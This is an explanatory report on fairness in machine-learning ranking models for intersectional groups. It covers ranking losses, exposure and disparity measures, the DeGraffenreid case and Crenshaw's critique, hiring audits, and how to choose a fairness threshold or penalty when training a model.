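# Fair Ranking Models for Intersectional Groups and the Choice of a Fairness Threshold

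## How ranking models work and why overlapping identities matter

A ranking model scores every person or item in a pool and sorts them by score. Employers and universities use such models to sort applicants, and lenders and health services can use them to decide whose file comes first. Fair ranking is the study of whether the resulting order disadvantages some groups of people, and of how to build models that keep the disadvantage within a stated limit. Early work compared groups by one attribute at a time, such as women with men. Later work also covers groups defined by several attributes at once, because a list can be balanced by sex and by race and still contain no Black women.

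Hiring is the most disputed use. The Spokesman-Review, in *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026), reported on a lawsuit accusing Workday, the dominant human-resources platform, of discriminating against older, minority and disabled applicants through its AI tools. The groups in these allegations overlap, since an older Black applicant with a disability belongs to all three. Researchers have begun to test language models for the same kind of discrimination. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses an experiment in which Wilson and Caliskan had three language models rank sets of 80 equally qualified candidates, who differed in race and gender, for jobs in nine occupations.

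Software that matches candidates to jobs returns an ordered shortlist rather than a separate yes or no for each person, so one candidate can move up only if another moves down. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that, because the output is a ranking, fairness definitions written for yes-or-no classifiers carry over imperfectly.

### From examples to an ordered list

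The simplest ranker involves no learning. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of an admissions officer with eight applicants. Each applicant has three marks from 1 to 5, for school grades and for the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a US admissions test. The officer adds up each applicant's marks, sorts the applicants by total and interviews the first four. Those four places are the top-k of the ranking, with k = 4.

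Learning to rank replaces the officer's formula with one that a computer estimates from examples. The training data list each past candidate's features (grades, test marks, words in an essay) and an outcome, such as the candidate's standing at graduation. The computer fits a function that predicts the outcome from the features. After the developer checks this model on candidates left out of the training data, it scores this year's applicants and sorts them.

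What "fits" means depends on the method. A widely used one is RankNet, which Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains from first principles. RankNet learns from pairs. Suppose candidate a did better than candidate b in the training data, and the model currently gives them scores s(a) and s(b). RankNet turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a belongs above b, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

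loss(a, b) = log(1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b))))

With Burges's constant for the steepness of the curve set to 1, the loss is 0.13 if a leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 2.13 if a trails by two points. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the total loss over all such pairs. Burges compares each pair's effect to equal forces pushing a up and b down, which are stronger the more wrong the current order is.

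The formula is the same whatever the model ranks. *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) applies this loss to a problem in quantum chemistry, where the "candidates" are components of a wavefunction. The formula also doesn't refer to groups, so the model learns patterns in the training examples even when they involve group membership. Zehlike and colleagues give an example in which they randomly draw six of eight applicants as training data, and every man drawn happens to rank above every woman drawn. A model trained on those six can easily treat sex as a useful predictor and may then rank the remaining man above the remaining woman, although her true score is higher.

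### NDCG and exposure

To say how accurate a ranking is, most researchers use normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It adds up the true scores of the people in the top k, dividing each by a discount that grows with the rank:

DCG = Y(1)/log₂(2) + Y(2)/log₂(3) + … + Y(k)/log₂(k + 1)

Y(1) is the true score of the person ranked first, Y(2) that of the person ranked second, and so on. NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking has an NDCG of 1.

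In the admissions example, the four highest totals are 14, 12, 11 and 10, which give a discounted sum of 31.4. Three of these applicants are men and one is a woman, though half of all applicants are women. If the officer replaces the man in fourth place with the next woman on the list, who has 8 points, the sum falls to 30.5 and NDCG to 0.97. The top four then includes two women and two men, but still excludes both Black applicants, who rank sixth and seventh by score.

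Two papers that report NDCG need not mean quite the same thing by it. Zehlike and colleagues enter the score itself into the sum, while Burges enters 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. With grades from 0 to 4, the top grade then counts fifteen times as much as a grade of 1, instead of four times. NDCG is also awkward to train on directly, because a small change in a score has no effect until two candidates trade places, and then the value jumps. Hence the detour through pairs. (LambdaRank, RankNet's successor, multiplies each pair's push by the change in NDCG that swapping the two would cause.)

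An accurate ranking can still be unfair. NDCG is one number for the whole list, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that it can be high even when the model systematically places one group lower.

The usual remedy is to measure attention as well as accuracy. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, built their framework on the idea that a ranking distributes exposure, meaning the attention that a position can expect to receive. Researchers can measure it: *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it as the share of users who examine a given position, and lists eye-tracking and experiments that swap results among the ways to estimate it. Most papers skip the measurement and assume a curve, usually the same discount as in NDCG:

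exposure at a rank = 1/log₂(rank + 1)

First place then has an exposure of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. This curve is a convention, and Zehlike and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a definition of exposure. A recruiter who reads only the first page, for example, gives no attention to anyone below it, whereas the curve falls gradually. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports both an average over the whole list and a separate measure of changes in the visible top, because the average mostly reflects shifts far down the list, which have little practical effect.

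Statistical parity, the oldest criterion of group fairness, can be applied to rankings by measuring exposure. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Piccirillo, 2025) defines statistical parity as an equal probability of a favourable outcome for the protected group and for everyone else. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives a version for rankings, which requires that groups receive equal exposure. Parity ignores merit, but other definitions make exposure proportional to a group's average merit. Those definitions help only if the scores measure merit fairly.

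### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

All of these measures require someone to define the groups. The argument that it is wrong to group people by race and sex separately comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised what she called the single-axis framework of US antidiscrimination law, which treats discrimination as based on either race or sex. Her first example was a suit by five Black women against General Motors.

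General Motors' St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers were Black women, 137 of whom it had hired that year. In January 1974, a recession led to layoffs under a "last hired, first fired" rule. The plant laid off everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

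In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the women, holding that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed because General Motors had been hiring women for years, though Crenshaw points out that all of them were white. The court proposed merging the race claim with another suit against the company. It also worried that allowing a combined claim would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

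The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw acknowledges that some other courts had found that Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, does protect Black women. But even those courts, she says, seemed to regard such claims as different from an ordinary sex discrimination case. She argues that a court following the *DeGraffenreid* approach protects Black women only where their experience matches that of white women or of Black men.

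Another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows a problem that no change of legal doctrine can remove: a group may be too small for its statistics to establish discrimination. The court did not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she could rely only on statistics about Black women. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought them up to their expected share of supervisors, and the court declined to find discrimination on such small numbers.

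### Two ways of dividing people up

The district court was right that combining protected attributes produces many groups. An intersectional group consists of people who share the same value on every protected attribute, so each person belongs to exactly one. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of three genders, three races and two disability statuses, which make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 groups, one of them non-disabled Black women. Adding age in four bands raises the number to 72. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly, the size of each group would fall from about 56 people to about 14, and real applicants are rarely spread evenly. A top 10 cannot include someone from every group, even when there are only 18.

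Overlapping groups are defined by one or more attributes, so the same applicant can count as a woman, a Black person, a Black woman and a non-disabled Black woman. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) call this union of single-attribute and intersectional groups "gerrymandering groups". Adding one to the number of values of each attribute (for "any"), multiplying the results, and subtracting one for the group that contains everybody gives the number of overlapping groups. The 18 intersectional groups therefore become 4 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 47 overlapping groups.

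The choice between the two affects what a test can find. Testing women and Black people separately may miss harm to Black women. Testing only the 18 smallest cells may miss a moderate disadvantage shared by all the cells of women, because each cell is too small to show it. Testing overlapping groups can detect both, but it requires many more comparisons. Zehlike and colleagues caution that multiplying attributes together does not by itself mean that a method addresses intersectional discrimination. Crenshaw's claim was about how disadvantage arises, which a cross-tabulation does not show.

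### Six people on a shortlist

Criscuolo and colleagues give a small example of the problem in which six candidates reach the selected part of a ranking. The formula above gives the values in the exposure column.

| Rank | Gender | Race | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Hispanic | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | White | 0.63 |
| 3 | Woman | White | 0.50 |
| 4 | Man | Black | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | Hispanic | 0.39 |
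| 6 | Man | Black | 0.36 |

The six-person list has three women and three men, and two people of each race. An auditor who checks gender and race separately finds nothing wrong, yet the list contains no Black woman and no Hispanic man. It could have included one person from each of the six combinations of gender and race and kept the same balance.

Whether the list is unfair depends on who applied, which the example doesn't specify. If no Black women applied, any fault lies in recruitment rather than in the ranking. Measuring fairness therefore requires data on the whole applicant pool.

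The women and men hold the same number of places, but mean exposure is about 0.63 for the women and 0.47 for the men, a ratio of 0.75, because the women come first in each pair. The gap by race is wider, with mean exposure of 0.69 for the Hispanic candidates and 0.39 for the Black candidates, a ratio of 0.57.

A better order could narrow the gap between women and men but not remove it, because first place carries so much exposure. The closest arrangement gives one gender ranks 1, 5 and 6 and the other ranks 2, 3 and 4, and the ratio is still only 0.90. Exact equality requires chance, such as a coin toss between the order above and the same order with the men first in each pair, so that exposure evens out on average. Some disparity is therefore unavoidable in a single short list, and someone has to decide how much to allow.

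### The fairness threshold

That number, the fairness threshold, is the largest disparity between groups that a ranking can have and still pass. Most of the definitions that Gohar and Cheng collect include such a tolerance. Its symbol varies, but this report uses ε. The difference in mean exposure between women and men in the shortlist is 0.16, so under that measure of disparity the shortlist passes at ε = 0.2 and fails at ε = 0.1. The limit can also apply to a ratio. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes a constraint in which the lowest group exposure divided by the highest must be at least a given value.

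A fairness threshold means little without the measure and the groups it applies to. The US four-fifths rule, for example, uses a threshold of 0.8 to compare selection rates. If equal numbers of women and men applied, their selection rates are equal and the shortlist passes. If the same threshold is applied to exposure, the shortlist fails because the ratio is 0.75. If some of the applicants were Black women and they are counted as a group, their selection rate is zero, so the shortlist fails at any threshold above zero.

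In hiring and admissions, "threshold" often means the selection cutoff, the score at which a candidate is selected. The admissions officer with four interview places has a cutoff of 10 points, and a fifth place would lower it to 8. The fairness threshold ε instead limits the gap between groups, and an organization can change either threshold without changing the other.

Many developers do not write ε down but instead choose how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy during training, and that choice results in some level of disparity. The remaining questions are how to train a model whose rankings meet a given threshold, for intersectional and overlapping groups as well as for women and men, and who may choose that threshold, which training data cannot determine.

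## Measuring disparity between intersectional groups

Moderate disparities in single attributes can combine into a larger one. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 in each of four groups, and the employer interviews the top 162. The selection rates are 0.50 for White men, 0.40 for White women, 0.40 for Black men and 0.32 for Black women.

The rate is 0.45 for all men and 0.36 for all women, so the impact ratio for gender is 0.36/0.45 = 0.80. The ratio for race is also 0.80, and both comparisons just satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the ratio between Black women and White men is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

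Being a woman multiplies the chance of an interview by 0.8, and being Black does the same, so being a Black woman multiplies it by 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). A third attribute with the same effect would lower the ratio to 0.51. With only two attributes, each would need a ratio of about 0.89 on its own for the worst-treated group to reach 0.80.

The gap can be far larger. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, quotes an example by Kearns and colleagues, who coined the term "fairness gerrymandering" for this problem. A classifier accepts every Black man and every White woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. The ratios for gender and race are therefore both 1, while the ratio for the intersection is 0.

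### Ratios and shares

The figure of 0.64 is the worst-group impact ratio. If r(g) is the selection rate of group g, then:

worst-group impact ratio = lowest r(g) / highest r(g)

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes comparing the extremes in this way to extend any existing group measure to intersections. Foulds, Islam and colleagues, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2020), put a limit on the ratio between every pair of groups g and h:

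e^(−ε) ≤ r(g)/r(h) ≤ e^ε

Differential fairness limits the ratio between groups' rates with a threshold ε on a logarithmic scale, so a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to ε = 0.22 and a ratio of 0.64 to ε = 0.45. An employer that meets the limit for the intersectional groups also meets it for each attribute alone. The rate for women is an average of the rates for White women and Black women, so the ratio between women and men can't be more extreme than the worst ratio among the four groups.

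The ratio depends on the comparison group. Black women's rate is 0.64 of White men's but 0.79 of the overall rate of 0.405, just below the 0.80 threshold. A ratio can also improve without helping anyone. If the employer rejected ten more White men and left those places empty, the worst-group ratio would rise to exactly 0.80, even though no more Black women would get interviews.

The selection rate of the worst-off group, meaning the share of its applicants who get interviews, doesn't have this flaw. It stays at 0.32 until more Black women get interviews. Gohar and Cheng trace the focus on the worst-off group to the philosopher John Rawls, whose principle accepts inequality but aims to make that group as well off as possible. An auditor can also measure a group's share of the interviews, but has to compare it with the group's share of the applicants, because a small group can have a small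 share of the interviews even when its selection rate equals everyone else's. Black women receive 20% of the interviews and are 25% of the applicants.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related standard in which a model's performance, such as its accuracy, must reach a set level for every group, regardless of how it performs for the others. The threshold is then a minimum for each group rather than a limit on the gap between groups. With a minimum selection rate of 0.30, the example passes.

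Divergence measures compare all the groups' shares of the top k with a target distribution at once. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(g) · ln(p(g)/q(g))

Here p(g) is the group's share of the places, q(g) is its target share, and the sum runs over all groups. D is zero when every group's share equals its target share. Someone has to choose the target, which could be the groups' shares of applicants, of qualified applicants or of the local population.

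The table gives the results for the example, with shares of applicants as the target.

| Measure | Gender alone, or race alone | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest selection rate / highest | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Highest selection rate − lowest | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Worst-off group's share of places / its share of applicants | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Divergence from the target shares | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A divergence of 0.012 means little to most people. Half the sum of the absolute differences between actual and target shares is easier to explain. Here it is 0.06, so about 6% of the interviews would have to go to other groups to match the target. The Kullback–Leibler formula can also understate exclusion. If the employer interviewed no Black women and split the places equally among the other three groups, D would be only 0.29, whereas it would be infinite with p and q swapped.

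### Measures that use the order

Selection rates treat everyone above the cutoff alike. To compare positions, an auditor can calculate each group's mean exposure, E(g), and take the largest gap:

exposure gap = highest E(g) − lowest E(g)

In the six-person shortlist from Criscuolo and colleagues, the intersectional gap is 0.30, between Hispanic women and Black men. If Black women applied and the auditor assigns zero exposure to applicants who missed the shortlist, the gap becomes 0.69.

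The length of the list matters even more. Suppose a ranking of 1,000 applicants, half of them women, places every man above every woman. The usual exposure curve falls so slowly after the first few places that mean exposure is about 0.141 for the men and 0.105 for the women. The gap is only 0.036, so this completely segregated ranking passes at ε = 0.05. The organization should therefore either adjust the limit on the exposure gap for the length of the list or use the ratio of the two means, which is 0.74 here.

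Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, count pairs of people instead. They designed their criteria for combining several rankings, such as those of an admissions committee, into one, but the criteria also apply to a single ranking. A group's score is the share of pairs, each made up of one member and one non-member, in which the member ranks higher. With n people in the ranking and |G| in the group:

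score(G) = pairs in which the member of G ranks higher / (|G| × (n − |G|))

A score of 1 means the whole group is at the top, 0 means it is at the bottom, and 0.5 is parity. Attribute rank parity (ARP) is the largest difference in score between two groups of the same attribute, such as two races. Intersectional rank parity (IRP) is the largest difference in score between two intersectional groups. A ranking satisfies MANI-Rank if every attribute's ARP and the IRP are at or below one limit. Cachel and colleagues write the limit as Δ, and it plays the role of ε. They also allow a separate limit for each attribute, but not for each group, since even a few attributes produce too many groups to set limits one by one.

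In the six-person shortlist, the woman ranks higher in six of the nine mixed-gender pairs. The women's score is therefore 0.67, the men's is 0.33, and the ARP for gender is 0.33. For race, the scores are 0.75 for the White candidates, 0.63 for the Hispanic candidates and 0.13 for the Black candidates. The White candidates do best on this pairwise measure, but the Hispanic candidates have the highest mean exposure because one of them holds first place.

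Cachel and colleagues tested whether both kinds of limit are necessary. They simulated 90 candidates of five races and three genders, six in each of the 15 combinations, and combined 150 rankings of them with a limit of 0.1. When they limited only ARP, IRP stayed well above 0.1. When they limited only IRP, the ARP for gender stayed too high.

The second result differs from the one for selection rates, where a limit on the intersection is enough, because the denominator of the score depends on group size. For two groups of equal size, the difference in score is the difference in how many people their members outrank on average, divided by the number of people outside each group. There are 84 people outside a group of six but only 60 outside a gender of 30. If every combination that includes men leads every combination that includes women by a score difference of 0.10, the same lead gives a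 difference of 0.14 between men and women as a whole.

Cachel and colleagues also combined rankings of 200 students by mathematics, reading and writing scores, from a public dataset that models exam results. The ordinary combined ranking had an ARP of 0.14 for gender, 0.30 for race and 0.34 for whether a student received subsidised lunches, and an IRP of 0.52. With a limit of 0.05, their methods brought all four down to 0.05 or less.

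Counting every pair equally suits decisions where the whole order matters, such as dividing scholarship money, but it suits shortlists less well. If 500 women hold ranks 251 to 750 and 500 men hold the ranks above and below them, both genders score 0.5 and the ARP is zero, even though the top 250 are all men.

### Averages, maxima and the number of groups

An average over groups can hide the group that does worst. Suppose that 17 of 18 equal-sized groups have a selection rate of 0.40 and the other has 0.10. The average distance from the overall rate is only 0.03. With 71 groups at 0.40 and one at 0.10, the average distance falls to 0.008. The worst-group impact ratio is 0.25 in both cases.

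Weighting by size has a similar effect. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population and limit the largest result:

share(g) × |r(g) − r(all)| ≤ ε

In the hiring example, the largest weighted gap is 0.023 for gender and 0.024 for the four groups, so the measure is almost the same for ratios of 0.80 and 0.64. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population is essentially unprotected, because even the largest possible gap passes.

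They also found that the weighting creates a perverse incentive, because a developer could pass more easily by collecting less data on minorities. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.85 overall and 0.15 for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is the difference in accuracy multiplied by the group's share of the data, or 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model treats the group no worse. Kearns and colleagues used the weighting because estimates for small groups are unreliable, but it also lets a model treat a group worse when there is less data on it.

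A limit on the maximum gap protects every group equally but gets harder to meet as the number of groups grows, because adding a group can raise the maximum but never lower it. There are 153 pairs among 18 groups and 2,556 among 72, and when groups are small, chance alone can produce a large gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work by Islam and colleagues showing that algorithms can satisfy limits on single attributes and still have severe intersectional disparities, and that these disparities grow with the number of attributes and the strength of their interaction.

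The number of groups has no natural limit. Himmelreich and colleagues combine three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities to get 2,592 groups before adding age. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that a thousand or more fairness constraints can make the best available solution worse or leave no solution at all. It also notes that nobody has a clear rule for when to stop dividing people. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) limits the number of groups by testing only full combinations of the chosen attributes, rather than every subgroup that one could define from them.

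An impact ratio of 0.80 is therefore a much stricter demand across 72 groups than between women and men.

### Conflicting results on one system

Measures can also conflict because they test for different kinds of equality. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* explains how a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B. A model selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 50 people from A, 40 of whom are qualified, and 32 from B, 16 of whom are qualified. The share of selected people who are qualified is therefore 80% in A and 50% in B.

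Experiments are weaker evidence than this arithmetic. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested two face-recognition models and reported heavy disagreement between measures, with a disagreement index of about 1.1 for one model and 1.0 for the other, where 0 means full agreement. But it grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographic traits. In the sample results, accuracy and both error rates also ranked the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index may partly reflect that high accuracy is good while a high error rate is bad.

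In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested an applicant-ranking system by applying nine measures to ten versions of the same applications. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, none failed and four fell in a middle band that calls for investigation. One of the four came from a measure of how far candidates move in the ranking, and three came from NDCG. Every check of selection into the top ten passed, so an auditor who used only those checks would have found nothing to investigate.

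### Changing an applicant's apparent identity

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, adapted the correspondence audit, a method from labour economics. Researchers send employers applications that match in everything relevant to the job but differ in a sign of identity, such as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in 2004 and found that applications with distinctively White names received more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Because the applications match, a gap in callbacks reflects treatment rather than differences in qualifications, which can explain some or all of a gap between real groups of applicants.

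In the new test, language models wrote 100 neutral CVs for each of five jobs, some for qualified candidates and some for unqualified ones. Including unqualified candidates makes it possible to detect undeserved promotion as well as undeserved demotion. The models then rewrote each CV in nine versions with different signs of sex, North African origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. A ranking model scored every CV by its similarity to the job description.

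The version that suggested an older woman with a disability moved candidates by 5.3 places on average. Dividing by the shortlist size of ten gives 0.53, just above the limit of 0.50. This result is hard to call discrimination, because the measure counts moves in both directions and the average score for this version rose slightly. The three NDCG results don't show discrimination by themselves either, since one of them concerned the neutral CVs.

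The measures based on rank would also miss a uniform penalty, because Yashwant and colleagues ranked each version only against other CVs of the same version. If the model deducted the same number of points from every applicant with a disability, their order among themselves would not change. Only the comparison of raw scores would reveal the penalty.

The researchers set most of the limits themselves and declared them in advance to prevent "threshold-shopping", their term for adjusting limits until the results look good. They also allow a second, looser set of limits for executives and lawyers. For example, the tolerated shift in score rises from 2% to 4%.

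Each version in this test changed several attributes at once, so we can't tell from the results whether a combination has an effect of its own. Testing two attributes for such an effect requires four versions: neither attribute, each one alone, and both. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) describes a hiring study by Weichselbaumer in which employers invited women with Turkish names less often than women with German names, and women with Turkish names and headscarves less often still. The study lacks the fourth case, a woman with a German name and a headscarf.

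### Additive and non-additive discrimination

Those four cases make it possible to calculate an interaction, the part of a disadvantage that the two attributes do not explain separately:

interaction = r(Black women) − r(White women) − r(Black men) + r(White men)

In the hiring example, the interaction is 0.32 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.02. Black women do slightly better than they would if the two disadvantages simply added together, yet the worst-group impact ratio is 0.64. In the example by Kearns and colleagues, where the classifier accepts only Black men and White women, the interaction is −2 and neither race nor gender has an effect alone.

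Kanubala and Valera call the first pattern multiple discrimination and use "intersectional" only for the second. The difference matters in law because separate disadvantages can support separate claims of race and sex discrimination, but a court might not recognise a claim based only on the combination, as in the General Motors case.

To see whether existing measures can tell the two patterns apart, Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. Each applicant had a gender, a race, an education, an income and savings. The sets differed in the bias that the researchers built in:

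| Dataset | Gender effect | Race effect | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions: the worst-group ratio, two versions of differential fairness and the size-weighted gap. All four gave higher values for additive bias than for purely intersectional bias, and the highest values when both were present. They conclude that the measures respond mainly to additive bias and often fail to detect non-additive bias, so audits may underestimate harm to people who face discrimination only at an intersection.

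The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the measures rise with intersectional bias but do not distinguish it from additive bias. When the researchers gradually strengthened the interaction, with no other bias present, all four measures rose steadily, much as they did for additive bias. Which dataset scores higher depends partly on how strong the researchers made each bias, and they drew each dataset only once.

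Two details of the design weaken the results further. First, the researchers rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. The near-zero values for the unbiased dataset therefore don't rule out that the measures report disparity where there is none. When the researchers trained a classifier on the data, some measures did report disparity in its predictions for the unbiased dataset. Second, the interaction effect in the intersectional dataset applies only to Black women. It therefore changes the averages for women and for Black people, which the researchers' own definition requires to be unaffected.

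Calculating the interaction directly would be a simple improvement, but its value depends on the scale. In the hiring example, it is 0.02 on an additive scale and zero on a multiplicative scale. An auditor should report it alongside the worst-group ratio, not in place of it, because Black women, whose ratio is 0.64, are at a disadvantage whether or not there is an interaction.

### Objections to parity between subgroups

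Some critics argue that no measure of this kind captures intersectionality. Kong makes three objections to the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if all combinations of attributes have roughly the same outcomes.

One objection to measuring parity between intersectional groups is that it considers the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, rather than of racism and sexism. Kong cites Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial face analysis, which found error rates between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The immediate cause may be that the training images include few Black women. To explain why, Kong points to the people who collect the images and to the shortage of Black women among developers. A parity limit on the finished model doesn't address how the images are collected or who the developers are.

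Kong also sees a dilemma in choosing the groups. Developers can keep dividing people into smaller groups indefinitely, or they can stop and leave the remaining subgroups unprotected, which is the gerrymandering the approach was meant to prevent.

The last objection is that fairness involves more than equal distribution. In *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a shorter version for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Kong argues that hiring 30% of the applicants in each of eight subgroups would not be enough to make a company's hiring fair. For example, if 20 of 1,000 applicants are Black women, a company that hires 30% of each group will have six Black women among its 300 new employees. Gohar and Cheng agree that equal hiring rates can't correct the under-representation of Black women in technology.

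To see how common this narrow reading is, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality against six themes from the sociologists Collins and Bilge. They found that 97% dealt with the complexity of overlapping identities, but only 53% discussed power. The standard was generous, since a paper had to answer only one guiding question on a theme, even implicitly, to count. When the reviewers required three answers, the share that discussed relations between social structures fell from 60% to 7%. The sample is small, and 19 of the papers may each have had only one reviewer.

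Ovalle and colleagues also object to treating power as something an algorithm has, since people choose what a model optimises. They quote Kasy and Abebe's question of who gets to make that choice, which also applies to the choice of ε.

None of these critics wants to abolish measurement. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright, and Kong does not ask researchers to give up categories. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating a model's properties, but they still propose measures an auditor could use. This position is reasonable, because although a worst-group ratio of 0.64 does not show why Black women get fewer interviews, an employer who saw only the two ratios of 0.80 would have no reason to ask. The objection about choosing groups is harder to answer, because no formula can settle which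 groups to include. Gohar and Cheng conclude that people from the affected groups should help decide.

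## Training a ranking model with a fairness term or constraint

Once an organization has settled on a measure of disparity and a set of groups, a developer can build both into training. Ordinary training searches for the model weights with the lowest ranking loss, such as RankNet's. A penalty adds the disparity to that loss:

minimize: ranking loss + λ × disparity

A constraint leaves the loss as it is and excludes every model whose rankings are too unequal:

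minimize: ranking loss, subject to disparity ≤ ε

A developer who uses a constraint must set the fairness threshold ε, while one who uses a penalty sets only its weight λ and finds out only after training how much disparity remains. Most fair ranking research uses penalties, largely because standard training algorithms can minimize a sum but cannot directly enforce a limit.

### Why a penalty weight is not a threshold

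Suppose a model trained only for accuracy has a disparity of 0.30, and that lowering the disparity to d raises the ranking loss by a × (0.30 − d)². The number a depends on the applicants and says how quickly accuracy suffers. The sum of loss and penalty is then lowest at:

d = 0.30 − λ/(2a)

With λ = 0.2, the remaining disparity is 0.10 if a = 0.5, 0.20 if a = 1 and 0.28 if a = 5. Three employers with these values of a who buy the same software and use the same λ would therefore get three different thresholds that nobody chose.

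Sometimes no weight gives the desired disparity. If the loss rises linearly as disparity falls, the disparity stays at 0.30 until λ passes a certain value and then drops to zero, so no λ reliably produces a disparity of 0.10.

Under favourable conditions, every disparity limit ε has a matching Lagrange multiplier λ. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* starts from a constraint and uses this link to introduce λ. However, it chooses λ first and computes the disparity "afterwards", rather than finding the λ that matches a given limit. Most later methods do the same.

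A developer can use trial and error to find a weight on the fairness term that meets a stated threshold. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, suggest training with several weights and using validation data to pick one that satisfies a given rule, such as the four-fifths rule. In their own experiments, they set no such rule and leave the choice of weight open because they expect subjective factors to influence it.

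The training algorithm can also adjust λ, raising it while disparity exceeds ε and lowering it otherwise. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning in general, argues for constraints over fixed penalties. In one comparison, it tested the same 20 values as a fixed λ and as the speed at which λ adjusts. Fifteen worked as the speed and none worked as a fixed λ, although the paper notes that a finer search might have found one.

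The paper also lists objections to its own position. A hard limit can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants, and a penalty may suit something that an organization only wants to discourage. Adjusting λ can make training oscillate, because each step estimates disparity from a small batch of data. A model that meets the limit in training may also fail to meet it on new people, though penalties have the same weakness. The objection about sharp lines has little force where a rule already sets one, as the four-fifths rule does.

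### DELTR

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, introduced DELTR, which they describe as the first method to reduce discrimination in rankings during training. It gives each applicant a score s, a weighted sum of features, and turns the scores into probabilities of taking first place:

P(i) = e^s(i) / (sum of e^s(j) over all applicants j)

The ranking loss compares these probabilities with the ones that the training data imply. A group's exposure is the average probability of its members, and the penalty is the squared gap:

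penalty = max(0, exposure of the unprotected group − exposure of the protected group)²

If two men have scores of 2 and 1 and two women have scores of 1 and 0, their chances of first place are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The men average 0.37 and the women 0.13, so the gap is 0.23 and the penalty is 0.053.

The "max" makes the penalty zero once the protected group has at least as much exposure as the other group. Zehlike and colleagues designed it this way to rule out overcompensation. In a test on engineering students, those from public high schools already had more exposure than those from private schools, and DELTR left the ranking unchanged. Because the gap is squared, the push towards equality weakens as the gap shrinks. If accuracy pushes steadily the other way, halving the remaining gap therefore takes about twice the weight on the penalty.

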